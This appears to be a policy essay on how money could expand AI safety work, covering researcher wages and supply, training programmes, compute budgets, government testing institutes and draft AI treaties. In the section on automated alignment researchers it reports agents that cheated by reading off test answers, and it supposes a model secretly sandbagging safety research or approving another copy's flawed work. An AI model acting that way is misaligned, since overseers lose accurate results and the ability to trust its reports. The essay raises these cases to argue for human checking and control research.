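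Most spending on research and development goes on salaries. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee compared US government research spending with survey data on the pay of scientists and engineers, and found that a significant part of any increase in spending went into higher wages. The effect was particularly strong for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who do a lot of defence work. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much government research funding achieves could be 30% to 50% too high. Higher wages also made research more expensive for companies that received no government money, so some of them may have done less of it.

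How badly this affects AI safety depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. Suppose the field has 750 researchers earning $300,000 each, for a total of $225 million. If funders multiply that payroll by *m* and the elasticity is ε, then:

pay rises by a factor of *m*^(1/(1+ε))

the number of researchers rises by a factor of *m*^(ε/(1+ε))

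Multiplying the two gives *m*, so the whole budget goes to either more people or higher pay. This table shows the effect of doubling the payroll to $450 million.

| Supply elasticity | Researchers | Pay each | Cost of each extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | $600,000 | no extra researchers |
| 0.5 | 945 | $476,000 | $1.15 million |
| 1 | 1,061 | $424,000 | $724,000 |
| 2 | 1,191 | $378,000 | $511,000 |

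With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling spending would get funders 26% more researchers. About $132 million of the extra $225 million would go to raises for people already in the field. A tenfold increase would be even less efficient. Funders would spend $2.25 billion a year on about 1,600 researchers, who would earn $1.4 million each.

Nobody has measured the elasticity of labor supply in AI safety. It may be higher than in the professions Goolsbee studied, because AI safety is tiny compared with machine learning and software engineering, and people can move into it from both. It should also rise with time, as higher pay draws more students into training. In the short run, though, experienced researchers are the hardest to find, and the labs can outbid almost any nonprofit for them.

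The calculation also leaves out some benefits of higher pay. Higher pay may keep a good researcher from leaving for a job building more capable models, or let someone with a family accept a nonprofit job. A funder could try to pay more only to newcomers, but existing staff would soon notice.

Resolution's founding shows how a big grant can move researchers between organisations without adding many to the field. Its first researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies how AI systems learn. Resolution acknowledges that experienced founders are scarce and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else. It argues that researchers make faster progress working in one building than exchanging ideas between separate organisations every six months. That may be true, but the benefit would be better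 output from the same people, which is harder to check than a headcount.

### Paying eminent outsiders to switch fields

The field could increase the supply of researchers by recruiting people who have never worked on AI safety. Some people in the field have proposed paying famous mathematicians and computer scientists millions of dollars to switch. Hiring 100 of them at $5 million a year each would cost $500 million a year, which a field with close to $2 billion a year could afford.

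The case for trying to hire top technical researchers is fairly strong. They would add to the number of people working on AI safety, and many have supervised students for decades. They may also have the kind of judgement that AI safety most lacks. Resolution argues that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that researchers learn this through long experience and close mentoring. AI systems can now prove some difficult theorems, but Resolution argues that they are still worse than the best people at choosing which theorems are worth proving.

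In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the idea of paying famous mathematicians $5 million each to work on AI safety. He doubted they would produce great work, because they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties were, and neither they nor the funders could tell good work from bad. Mathematicians become famous in a field where other experts can check a proof and agree that it is right, but AI safety researchers often disagree about whether a result is even relevant.

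A mathematician who comes mainly for the money has little reason to give up the questions they enjoy. They may look for a version of AI safety that resembles their old work, and could end up writing elegant papers that nobody building AI can use.

Some evidence comes from biomedicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how researchers responded when the National Institutes of Health offered money for work on particular topics. Getting a scientist to move even slightly away from their usual subject took a lot of money. But the scientists who pursued these grants also seemed to be more productive, which may have made up for the extra cost.

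Ryan Hill and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025) and found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work has. This was true at all career stages and for scientists who turned to Covid-19 during the pandemic.

These findings count against paying just any eminent scientist to switch fields, but they aren't conclusive. Citations measure impact on other researchers, which isn't the same as making AI safer. The findings also describe what usually happens, while a funder who hires 50 stars might be happy if two of them had an important idea. And the new field can be close to the old one. Debate draws on complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve, so a complexity theorist could work on it using what they already know.

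Daniel Murfet, a member of Resolution's founding team, gave up a tenured job in pure mathematics to work on AI safety at Timaeus. There he helped apply singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how systems learn from data, to large AI models. His example shows that such a switch can work for someone who wants to make it, but it is little evidence about the people the proposal needs, who would come only for a large salary.

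A short trial would cost far less than a permanent job and would test motivation directly. According to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), Anthropic now offers established technical leaders a paid research placement of six weeks to six months. A nonprofit could do the same for professors on sabbatical, pairing each with an experienced safety researcher who could steer them towards useful problems. Tsimerman's institute may provide better evidence, but it is too new to have results.

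### Training programmes and the shortage of supervisors

The slower way to increase supply is to train newcomers. The best-known programme is MATS, which pairs promising researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. ARENA teaches the engineering skills that safety research needs. Larkin lists many more, most of which require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning.

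Many people want to work in AI safety. Research fellowships in the field were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than the entire technical workforce on any of the estimates above. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. On the policy side, more than 3,700 people applied for a single programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

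Training new researchers costs little compared with bidding for existing ones. ARENA received a grant of about $1.04 million in January 2025, according to *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, a page on Longterm Wiki, which collects grant records. If that paid for three courses of 30 people, each participant cost about $11,500. Even if only one in ten became a researcher who would not otherwise have become one, training would cost about $115,000 per extra researcher, a one-off cost on top of salary. A programme like MATS costs more per person because participants usually receive a stipend and also need compute and a mentor's time.

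MATS says that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded organisations in the field. But MATS is very selective, and some of its participants would have found jobs anyway. There is much less information about other programmes, especially short or remote ones. Applying the 80% to this year's 2,000 graduates would also be a mistake, because it would imply 1,600 hires and the field has far fewer openings than that.

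The main limit on hiring is a shortage of supervisors. John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Many said they could not take on more junior staff even when they had the money, because each senior researcher can guide only a few people before the quality of the work drops. MATS depends on donations for training, so it has a stake in the subject, and its report gives impressions from interviews rather than measurements. But Resolution describes a similar shortage.

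Suppose 150 of the field's 750 researchers can supervise, and each can take on one new person a year. The field can then add only 150 people a year, or 20%, however many graduates apply. The actual growth rate is 21%, but nobody has counted the supervisors, so the similarity may be a coincidence. In this example, higher salaries would raise the limit only if they brought in more people who could supervise.

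The shortage also affects who gets hired. Organisations without time to train anyone look for people who can already choose good problems and work on their own. They rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust, since they learn little from ordinary academic references. Some managers told MATS Research that even a three-month fellowship was too short to judge whether someone could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

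AI may make it harder for beginners to get hired. MATS Research found that experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice badly designed code, which junior engineers often accept and leave others to rewrite. The organisations expected that they would need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. If they are right, a programme that trains people only to run experiments could be preparing them for jobs that will soon be scarce.

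Funders could still ease the shortage by paying for research managers, who help several junior researchers plan and finish their projects and don't need to be great researchers themselves. They could also pay senior people to spend more time supervising, or fund two-year jobs for researchers who have finished a fellowship but aren't ready to lead a team. Resolution suggests similar jobs, modeled on postdoctoral positions, for younger researchers with their own ideas. It does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so others will have to provide most of that training.

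## Compute, model testing and secure facilities

The estimate of $450,000 a year for one safety researcher leaves out compute, which some researchers hardly need and others use heavily. Some studies cannot be done, whatever the budget, unless the company that built the model agrees to them.

### Which research needs compute

Someone trying to prove when debate between AI systems would work needs little more than a laptop. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, can start with models small enough to run on a single chip. Control experiments like Redwood's need stronger models, but researchers can pay the company that runs the model for each use instead of running the hardware themselves.

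Experiments that involve training cost much more. To find out whether a new training method makes a model more honest, a researcher trains one copy with the method and one without, then tests both. Testing ten versions of the method three times each takes 60 training runs, because each test requires two copies. The cost of each run rises steeply with the size of the model.

Researchers can't always save money by using small models. A model too weak to plan a deception is no use for testing a method of detecting deception, and a safeguard that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Small models are good for ruling out bad ideas cheaply, but someone still has to test the remaining ideas on strong models.

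### One team's annual bill

Most compute budgets depend on two prices, the hourly rent for a chip and the fee for using a company's model. The example below assumes a rent of $3 an hour for NVIDIA's H100, a widely rented AI chip, although prices vary between suppliers and change quickly. Companies charge for model use by the number of tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written.

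Suppose a control experiment has 1,000 tasks, and the model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 on each. Reading costs $1,000 and writing costs $500, for a total of $1,500. The table uses assumed quantities to estimate a year's bill for a team of ten that runs 300 of these experiments and also trains its own models.

| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for everyday experiments | 64 chips all year at $3 an hour | $1.68 million |
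| One large training experiment | 512 chips for two weeks at $3 an hour | $0.52 million |
| Fees for control experiments | 300 at $1,500 | $0.45 million |
| AI coding tools | $2,000 a month for each researcher | $0.24 million |
| Total | | $2.89 million |

That is about $290,000 per researcher, which raises the full cost of each from $450,000 to about $740,000. Resolution's grant implies a similar amount or more. The total would be $2.2 million at a rental price of $2 an hour and $4.4 million at $5. A team that trained no models would pay for only the last two items, or $69,000 per researcher.

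### NVIDIA's commitment and other donated compute

In October 2026 NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, promised British researchers five years of compute, which it valued at $250 million. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reported that $50 million a year would go to academic labs working on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The labs include Oxford, University College London and Imperial College, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026), but NVIDIA had not said how it would divide the compute among them.

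At $3 an hour, $50 million would rent about 1,900 chips for a year, enough to meet the chip needs of about 23 teams like the one above. The actual number depends on how NVIDIA values the compute, because a donor can announce a bigger gift for the same compute by counting it at list price rather than at what it costs to supply.

The labs will also need other funding to use the computing capacity. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that the support is computing capacity rather than grant payments, so it won't pay anyone's salary. Twenty-three teams of ten would cost over $100 million a year before compute. If the universities can't hire that many people, they may use some of the capacity for work they would otherwise have done on fewer chips.

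NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, made a similar gift through their family foundation. They bought about $108.3 million of computing time from the cloud company CoreWeave for universities and nonprofits, though not specifically for safety research. MITSMR Middle East's *Huang Foundation Donates $108M CoreWeave Compute for AI Research* noted that the purchase also supports CoreWeave, a company NVIDIA has backed in other ways.

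Governments can supply compute too. In June a committee of the US House of Representatives voted 29 to 0 in favour of giving a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that shares computing and data with researchers and students. The programme serves AI research in general, so safety researchers would compete with other users for computing time.

### Models at frontier scale

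Training a frontier model just to study it is beyond nearly every safety budget. Meta used 16,000 H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. Renting that many chips at $3 an hour each costs $1.15 million a day, or about $104 million for 90 days, and the resulting model would be well behind today's best.

AI companies now rent chips on a much larger scale. Rallies' *Nvidia Backs Reflection in $150M/Month SpaceXAI Deal and Unveils Robotics Safety System*, an item from an investor news feed, reports that one startup's access to chips at the Colossus 2 data centre costs $150 million a month. That is $1.8 billion a year, nearly as much as the highest estimate of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026.

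Studying an existing model takes far fewer chips than training one. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, cites an estimate that a cluster for testing frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. Renting them at H100 prices would cost $3.4 million to $13.5 million a year, which several current funders could afford.

Researchers outside the frontier labs can't buy the labs' models. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and labs guard these closely because anyone with a copy can run the model. A paying customer can send the model questions and read the answers, but can't inspect what happens inside it or retrain it freely. The lab may also block requests that look dangerous, including a researcher's test of whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

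Researchers can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and do almost anything with them. This is enough for a great deal of safety research, but not for learning whether a particular unreleased model is safe, which is often what a government or the public most wants to know. To find that out, outsiders need the company's consent or a law that requires access.

In the United States, model testing still depends on companies' consent. Companies began voluntarily sharing details of their models with the government under President Biden. In September 2026, President Trump asked them to police themselves under another voluntary pact, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

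The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier labs, Manifund reports. The inspections would look for security risks before a model's release, such as the model escaping from its test environment. The sum is small for a company the size of Anthropic, so the prize probably has a better chance of covering the costs of willing labs than of persuading unwilling ones to take part.

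### Public testing bodies

Governments have set up institutes to test models for dangerous abilities. The testers write tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and give the model the tools it would need. They try several arrangements of tools and instructions, because a poor setup can make a model look weaker than it is. Then they read long records of its work to see whether it really solved each task, guessed repeatedly until something worked, or failed because the task was faulty.

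The American body was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it was recently renamed. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Reports of its budget differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| up to $10M | Congress's allocation to CAISI for fiscal 2026 |
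| about $15M | the same $10M plus half of a two-year loan |
| at least $55M | all AI research at NIST, including CAISI's $10M |
| $28M | the president's request for CAISI for fiscal 2027 |
| $20M a year | a House bill's authorisation for 2027 to 2032 |
| $26M a year | IFP's estimate for a minimal version of CAISI |
| $84M a year | IFP's estimate for all its assigned work |

The $55 million comes from the 2026 spending agreement. Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, quotes wording that provides at least that much for NIST's AI research and measurement and up to $10 million for CAISI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups request more money, describes the $10 million as part of the $55 million.

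IFP reached $15 million by including a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The loan covers fiscal 2025 and 2026, so half of it counts towards each year. Because the loan then runs out, CAISI would have less money in 2027 if Congress only repeated the 2026 allocation.

The $84 million is IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs. IFP listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI plan gives CAISI and estimated the staff for each, at about $350,000 per person including overheads. The four main areas of work account for $52 million, or about 150 people. Management, contractors and compute make up the rest. IFP sets compute at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million, which is enough to rent about 217 chips for a year at $3 an hour. That is within the range for a testing cluster, so the estimate seems reasonable if CAISI mostly tests models rather than training them.

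Congress hasn't settled on a figure. The administration requested an increase from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The House bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress must still appropriate the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The Senate's version, the Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the new fiscal year.

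Besides its funding problems, the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings as of November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the government had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence the results, while others hope it will bring the center more attention and money. The public would benefit much less from an $84 million budget if the test results stayed secret.

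The UK AI Security Institute has a much larger budget. The Associated Press put the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of it, which implies roughly $80 million a year. The institute has said that it employs more than 100 technical staff, though some of its alignment researchers have since left for Resolution. US federal spending is about four times the British government's, so devoting the same share to testing as Britain does would cost the United States around $320 million a year. IFP calculates $850 million, which looks too high.

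The British institute also funds research elsewhere through its Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. At $450,000 per researcher, the fund would pay for about 80 people for one year, or fewer if it also paid for their compute.

Private donors who want to strengthen CAISI have no comparable channel. A proposed law, the EPIC Act, would create a nonprofit NIST Foundation that could accept money from philanthropists and companies for fellowships and joint projects. IFP thinks that CAISI would still need public money for its core work, and that the act may not pass.

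### A secure facility for testing models

Government testers who want to study a model's weights need somewhere safe to keep them. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposed an enlarged CAISI with its own protected computing facility. Setting it up would cost $155 million to $275 million, and running it $67 million to $155 million a year. Setup and five years of full operation would together cost $490 million to $1.05 billion.

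Chips would be a small part of the cost. The facility would have to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments, a standard that RAND calls Security Level 5. Its core would be air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. Some tests would use secret information, for example about nuclear weapons, which would make the facility an even more attractive target.

The proposal cites a finding by the consulting firm Gladstone AI that no existing data centre or AI lab is secure enough, so builders would have to do new security research first. Less sensitive tests could run on computers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Under the plan, construction would start 12 to 18 months after approval. The project would also need 80 to 150 technical staff, whom the government would have to recruit from the same small pool as other employers.

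These are planning estimates for a kind of building that doesn't exist yet, and they could easily be too low. For comparison, the Department of Energy usually spends $400 million to $600 million on an ordinary supercomputing facility, though such a facility has far more chips.

Even with the facility, companies could refuse to hand over their weights, and the proposal only asks the White House to examine whether existing laws would let the government require access. It would be sensible to obtain firm agreements or legal powers during the security research, and to start building once it is clear there will be models to test. Secure facilities might help persuade companies to agree, since fear of theft is one of their better reasons for refusing.

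### Using AI agents as safety researchers

If AI agents can do safety research, money might help overcome the shortage of researchers. A funder could rent a thousand agents tomorrow but would need years to train a thousand people.

Anthropic tested the idea in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The task simulated a future problem, supervising AI systems more capable than people. A weak AI model supervised the training of a stronger one, and the aim was for the stronger model to perform as well as it would have with perfect supervision. Two human researchers closed about a quarter of the gap to that level in a week. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They closed nearly all of the gap after about 800 hours of combined work.

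The agents' work, including the training runs, cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. A human researcher at $450,000 a year costs about $225 an hour, ten times as much.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. Two people working for a week are a weak benchmark, and the researchers had chosen a problem with an automatic score so that an agent could try an idea and learn immediately whether it helped. The agents' best method worked well on new mathematics problems but much less well on programming. When the researchers tried a method from the project on one of Anthropic's commercial models, they found no statistically significant improvement.

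Some agents also tried to cheat. One found that it could run the programs in a coding test and read off the correct answers, so it did not need the weak supervisor. The human researchers noticed and excluded such results. A funder paying for thousands of experiments would need people to keep checking for cheating, which may be harder to spot when the agents are more capable.

Many important questions in AI safety can't be scored automatically. Nobody can check in advance whether a method for detecting deception will work on a future model, and weak arguments that it will work can look convincing. People therefore still have to decide which questions matter, whether an experiment measures the right thing, and whether to trust the conclusion.

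How much can usefully be spent on agents then depends on how long their work takes to check. Suppose each of the field's 750 technical researchers spends 1,000 hours a year checking agents' work, and agents cost $22 an hour.

| Human checking per 100 agent-hours | Agent-hours per researcher per year | Useful spending on agents, whole field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100,000 | $1.65 billion |
| 10 hours | 10,000 | $165 million |
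| 50 hours | 2,000 | $33 million |

In the top row, each researcher supervises the equivalent of 50 full-time workers, and agents could absorb most of today's philanthropic money. In the bottom row, each researcher supervises the equivalent of one. Work with a clear score, or mathematics that a computer can check, is probably closer to the top, while research on what to measure is probably closer to the bottom. Nobody has measured these checking times across the field, and a funder should do so before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on agents.

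Other AI systems could do some of the checking, which would raise the limits. But if the agents and the checkers run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes. A model that was secretly working against its developers could also do poor safety research on purpose, or approve another copy's poor work. Control research therefore becomes more valuable as more of the budget goes to agents.

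## The legal work behind a binding AI treaty

A national law can make frontier labs open their models to outside researchers, but it applies only to companies that country controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A treaty could apply the same limits in both countries, and lawyers would have to write it, defend it and turn it into national law in every country that joined.

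### What makes an agreement binding

The main rules on treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governments adopted in 1969. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law. Whether an agreement qualifies depends on whether the states meant to create legal obligations, not on its title, so a "protocol" or an "accord" can be a treaty. Lawyers judge that intent mostly from the wording. "Shall" usually creates an obligation, while "should" and "intends to" usually don't.

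Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their own national law as an excuse for breaking it. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but it accepts many of these rules as customary law, which binds states because they consistently follow it out of a sense of legal obligation.

A binding treaty can still be hard to enforce, because no world police force can make a state comply. After a serious breach, the other parties may suspend their own obligations and demand compensation. States can also leave. The United States and the Soviet Union gave their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles an unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

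Political declarations create no legal obligations. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that neither country's policy depended on the other accepting the same limit, and that they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Declarations are quicker to agree on because no parliament has to approve them. Much of what *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews is also voluntary, including a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and a G7 code of conduct.

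### The stages of a treaty

| Stage | What happens | What lawyers produce |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments agree to negotiate and choose the subject | Terms of reference and a study of gaps in existing law |
| Drafting | A government or expert group writes a first text | Articles, definitions, technical annexes and a commentary |
| Negotiation | Delegations bargain over the wording | Alternative wordings, and advice on what each would require |
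| Signature | Governments settle the final text and sign it | Matching versions in each official language |
| Ratification | Each state formally consents to be bound | An explanation for parliament, and any reservations |
| National legislation | Each state makes its companies and agencies comply | Bills, regulations and penalties |
| Dispute settlement | States disagree about compliance | Claims, evidence and defences |

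A reservation is a statement that excludes or changes one of a state's duties under a treaty, if the treaty allows this. After signing a treaty but before ratifying it, a state must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't yet have to carry out the treaty's duties. Most treaties with many members take effect only when a set number of states have ratified them.

Negotiators can postpone the hardest questions by using a framework convention, which Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. States first accept general duties and later specify them in separate protocols. This worked for the ozone layer, where a 1985 convention contained almost no specific limits and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. But states may stop after the first step, because each protocol needs its own ratifications. A government can join an AI convention, take credit for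 it, and then refuse the protocol that limits training.

### How the United States can join

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. If all 100 vote, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 opponents can block it. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but in 1999 it rejected a ban on all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48.

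*Treaties Don't Exist* explains that in US law, "treaty" means only an agreement that has gone through this process. The word has a broader meaning in international law, so the United States can bind itself by other routes.

| Form | Binding under international law | Approval in the United States | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | No | None | Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons |
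| Sole executive agreement | Yes | President alone, within existing powers | The 1981 accords that freed US hostages in Iran |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Yes | Majorities in both houses | The 1972 interim agreement on Soviet and US missiles |
| Treaty in the US sense | Yes | Two-thirds of senators present | New START |

A congressional-executive agreement normally needs 60 senators to end debate, only seven fewer than a treaty needs, and it must also pass the House. Its main advantage is that Congress can approve the agreement and pass the law that carries it out in a single vote.

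A president acting alone could agree to share information about AI incidents, but couldn't create new crimes or spend money that Congress hasn't provided. A 1961 law also prevents presidents from accepting militarily significant limits on US armed forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. An agreement that limited military computing might fall under that law, so its supporters should plan on needing Congress.

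### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Its committee negotiated the treaty between 2022 and 2024, and non-members such as the United States and Japan took part.

The parties must make sure public authorities' AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. They must protect privacy and equality, provide for oversight, and hold someone responsible for harm. People whose rights a system seriously affects must be able to learn enough about the decision to challenge it. Governments must also assess risks repeatedly and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

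For companies that aren't working on a government's behalf, each party may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the rules, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act, according to their declarations in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

Parties don't have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still comply with other international law. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all. It also excludes most research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier lab could therefore train a model of any size, and an intelligence agency could use it, without breaching the convention.

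Even with these exemptions, ratification has been slow. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU and 20 countries have signed it. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and nobody else had done so by 23 October.

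The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and enters into force about three months after the fifth. Only the EU has ratified it, and the EU isn't a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. Fifteen members have signed, among them the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland. The United States signed under President Biden but hasn't ratified. The convention opened for signature more than two years ago and doesn't yet bind anyone.

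### A draft ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has written a far stricter text. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is meant for all countries. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published another version as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join. Both versions set the same main limits.

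Each country would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from building it. The book's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so the other countries would not have to prove intent.

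| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with under 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approval and possible monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from special exceptions |
| Owning chips equal to more than 16 NVIDIA H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |
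| Research into better training methods or AI chips | Monitored or banned |

These limits are low. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at half speed and $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.7 million. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used roughly four times as many operations. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴, which helps explain why the drafts leave groups of chips up to that size unmonitored. People could keep using existing AI models.

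The two versions differ most in who decides. In the book's draft, an International Superintelligence Agency has a 15-seat council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, none of which has a veto. A simple majority could order an inspection in any member country. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the other version starts with the United States and China as the only council members, and they decide unanimously. Either could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities, although both would also keep watch with their own intelligence services. Great powers would find the second arrangement easier to accept, but it offers less protection if one of them cheats.

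Under the book's draft treaty, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The draft sets up no court, but if the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

The most legally doubtful part of the draft treaty allows countries to use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, against AI facilities anywhere, including in countries that never joined. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty can't impose duties on a state without its consent. A treaty is also void if it conflicts with certain fundamental rules, and international lawyers generally count the ban on aggression among them. The draft relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence, but that right refers to an armed attack, and few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack. MIRI replies that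 states act against grave threats to their security with or without a treaty. The draft would at least require them to use proportionate force, explain their reasons publicly and stop when the danger has passed.

A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and afterwards it would still be open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms discourage withdrawal, but they could also make governments reluctant to sign.

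The book's draft treaty comes with a warning that its authors are not experts in international law, that its numbers are best guesses, and that several separate treaties would probably be needed. The draft could use a lawyer's help, since it doesn't say how many ratifications would bring it into force, and it makes the end of a military action depend on an agency called "AIAI" that it never defines.

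Those mistakes are easy to fix, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks that are harder to fix. The agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the US technological lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and there would be some risk of authoritarian abuse. Better algorithms could also make training below the limits dangerous. Scher and colleagues still prefer the agreement to a race towards superintelligence, but they accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

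### The 2026 proposals in Just Security

International lawyers have started to call for AI regulation in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that technology executives' warnings about AI demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Hongju Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama and knows how international agreements are made.

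Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Whether that is true depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, a race between both countries at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 4, it does better by racing whatever the other side does, and it would be tempted to sign a treaty and cheat. If racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner could lose control of its own AI, it prefers to hold back as long as the other side does.

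In the second case, a treaty can work if each side can check on the other. Martin and Kelly's second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Checking can't rescue a treaty in the first case because, as the national security publication War on the Rocks warns, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. Lawyers can write rules that reduce the fear of cheating, but Washington and Beijing will decide for themselves how dangerous it would be to win the AI race.

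### National laws, competition and lawsuits

Treaties bind states, so each country needs laws that bind its companies. Passing them can take a while, even after ratification. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but did not pass the main law to carry it out until October 1998.

Lawyers can save time by preparing model statutes early. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require frontier developers to report to the US government every quarter on how far they have automated AI research, and to report important changes within four business days. The blueprint is for a national law, but a government that already collected such reports would find it much easier to make honest declarations under a treaty.

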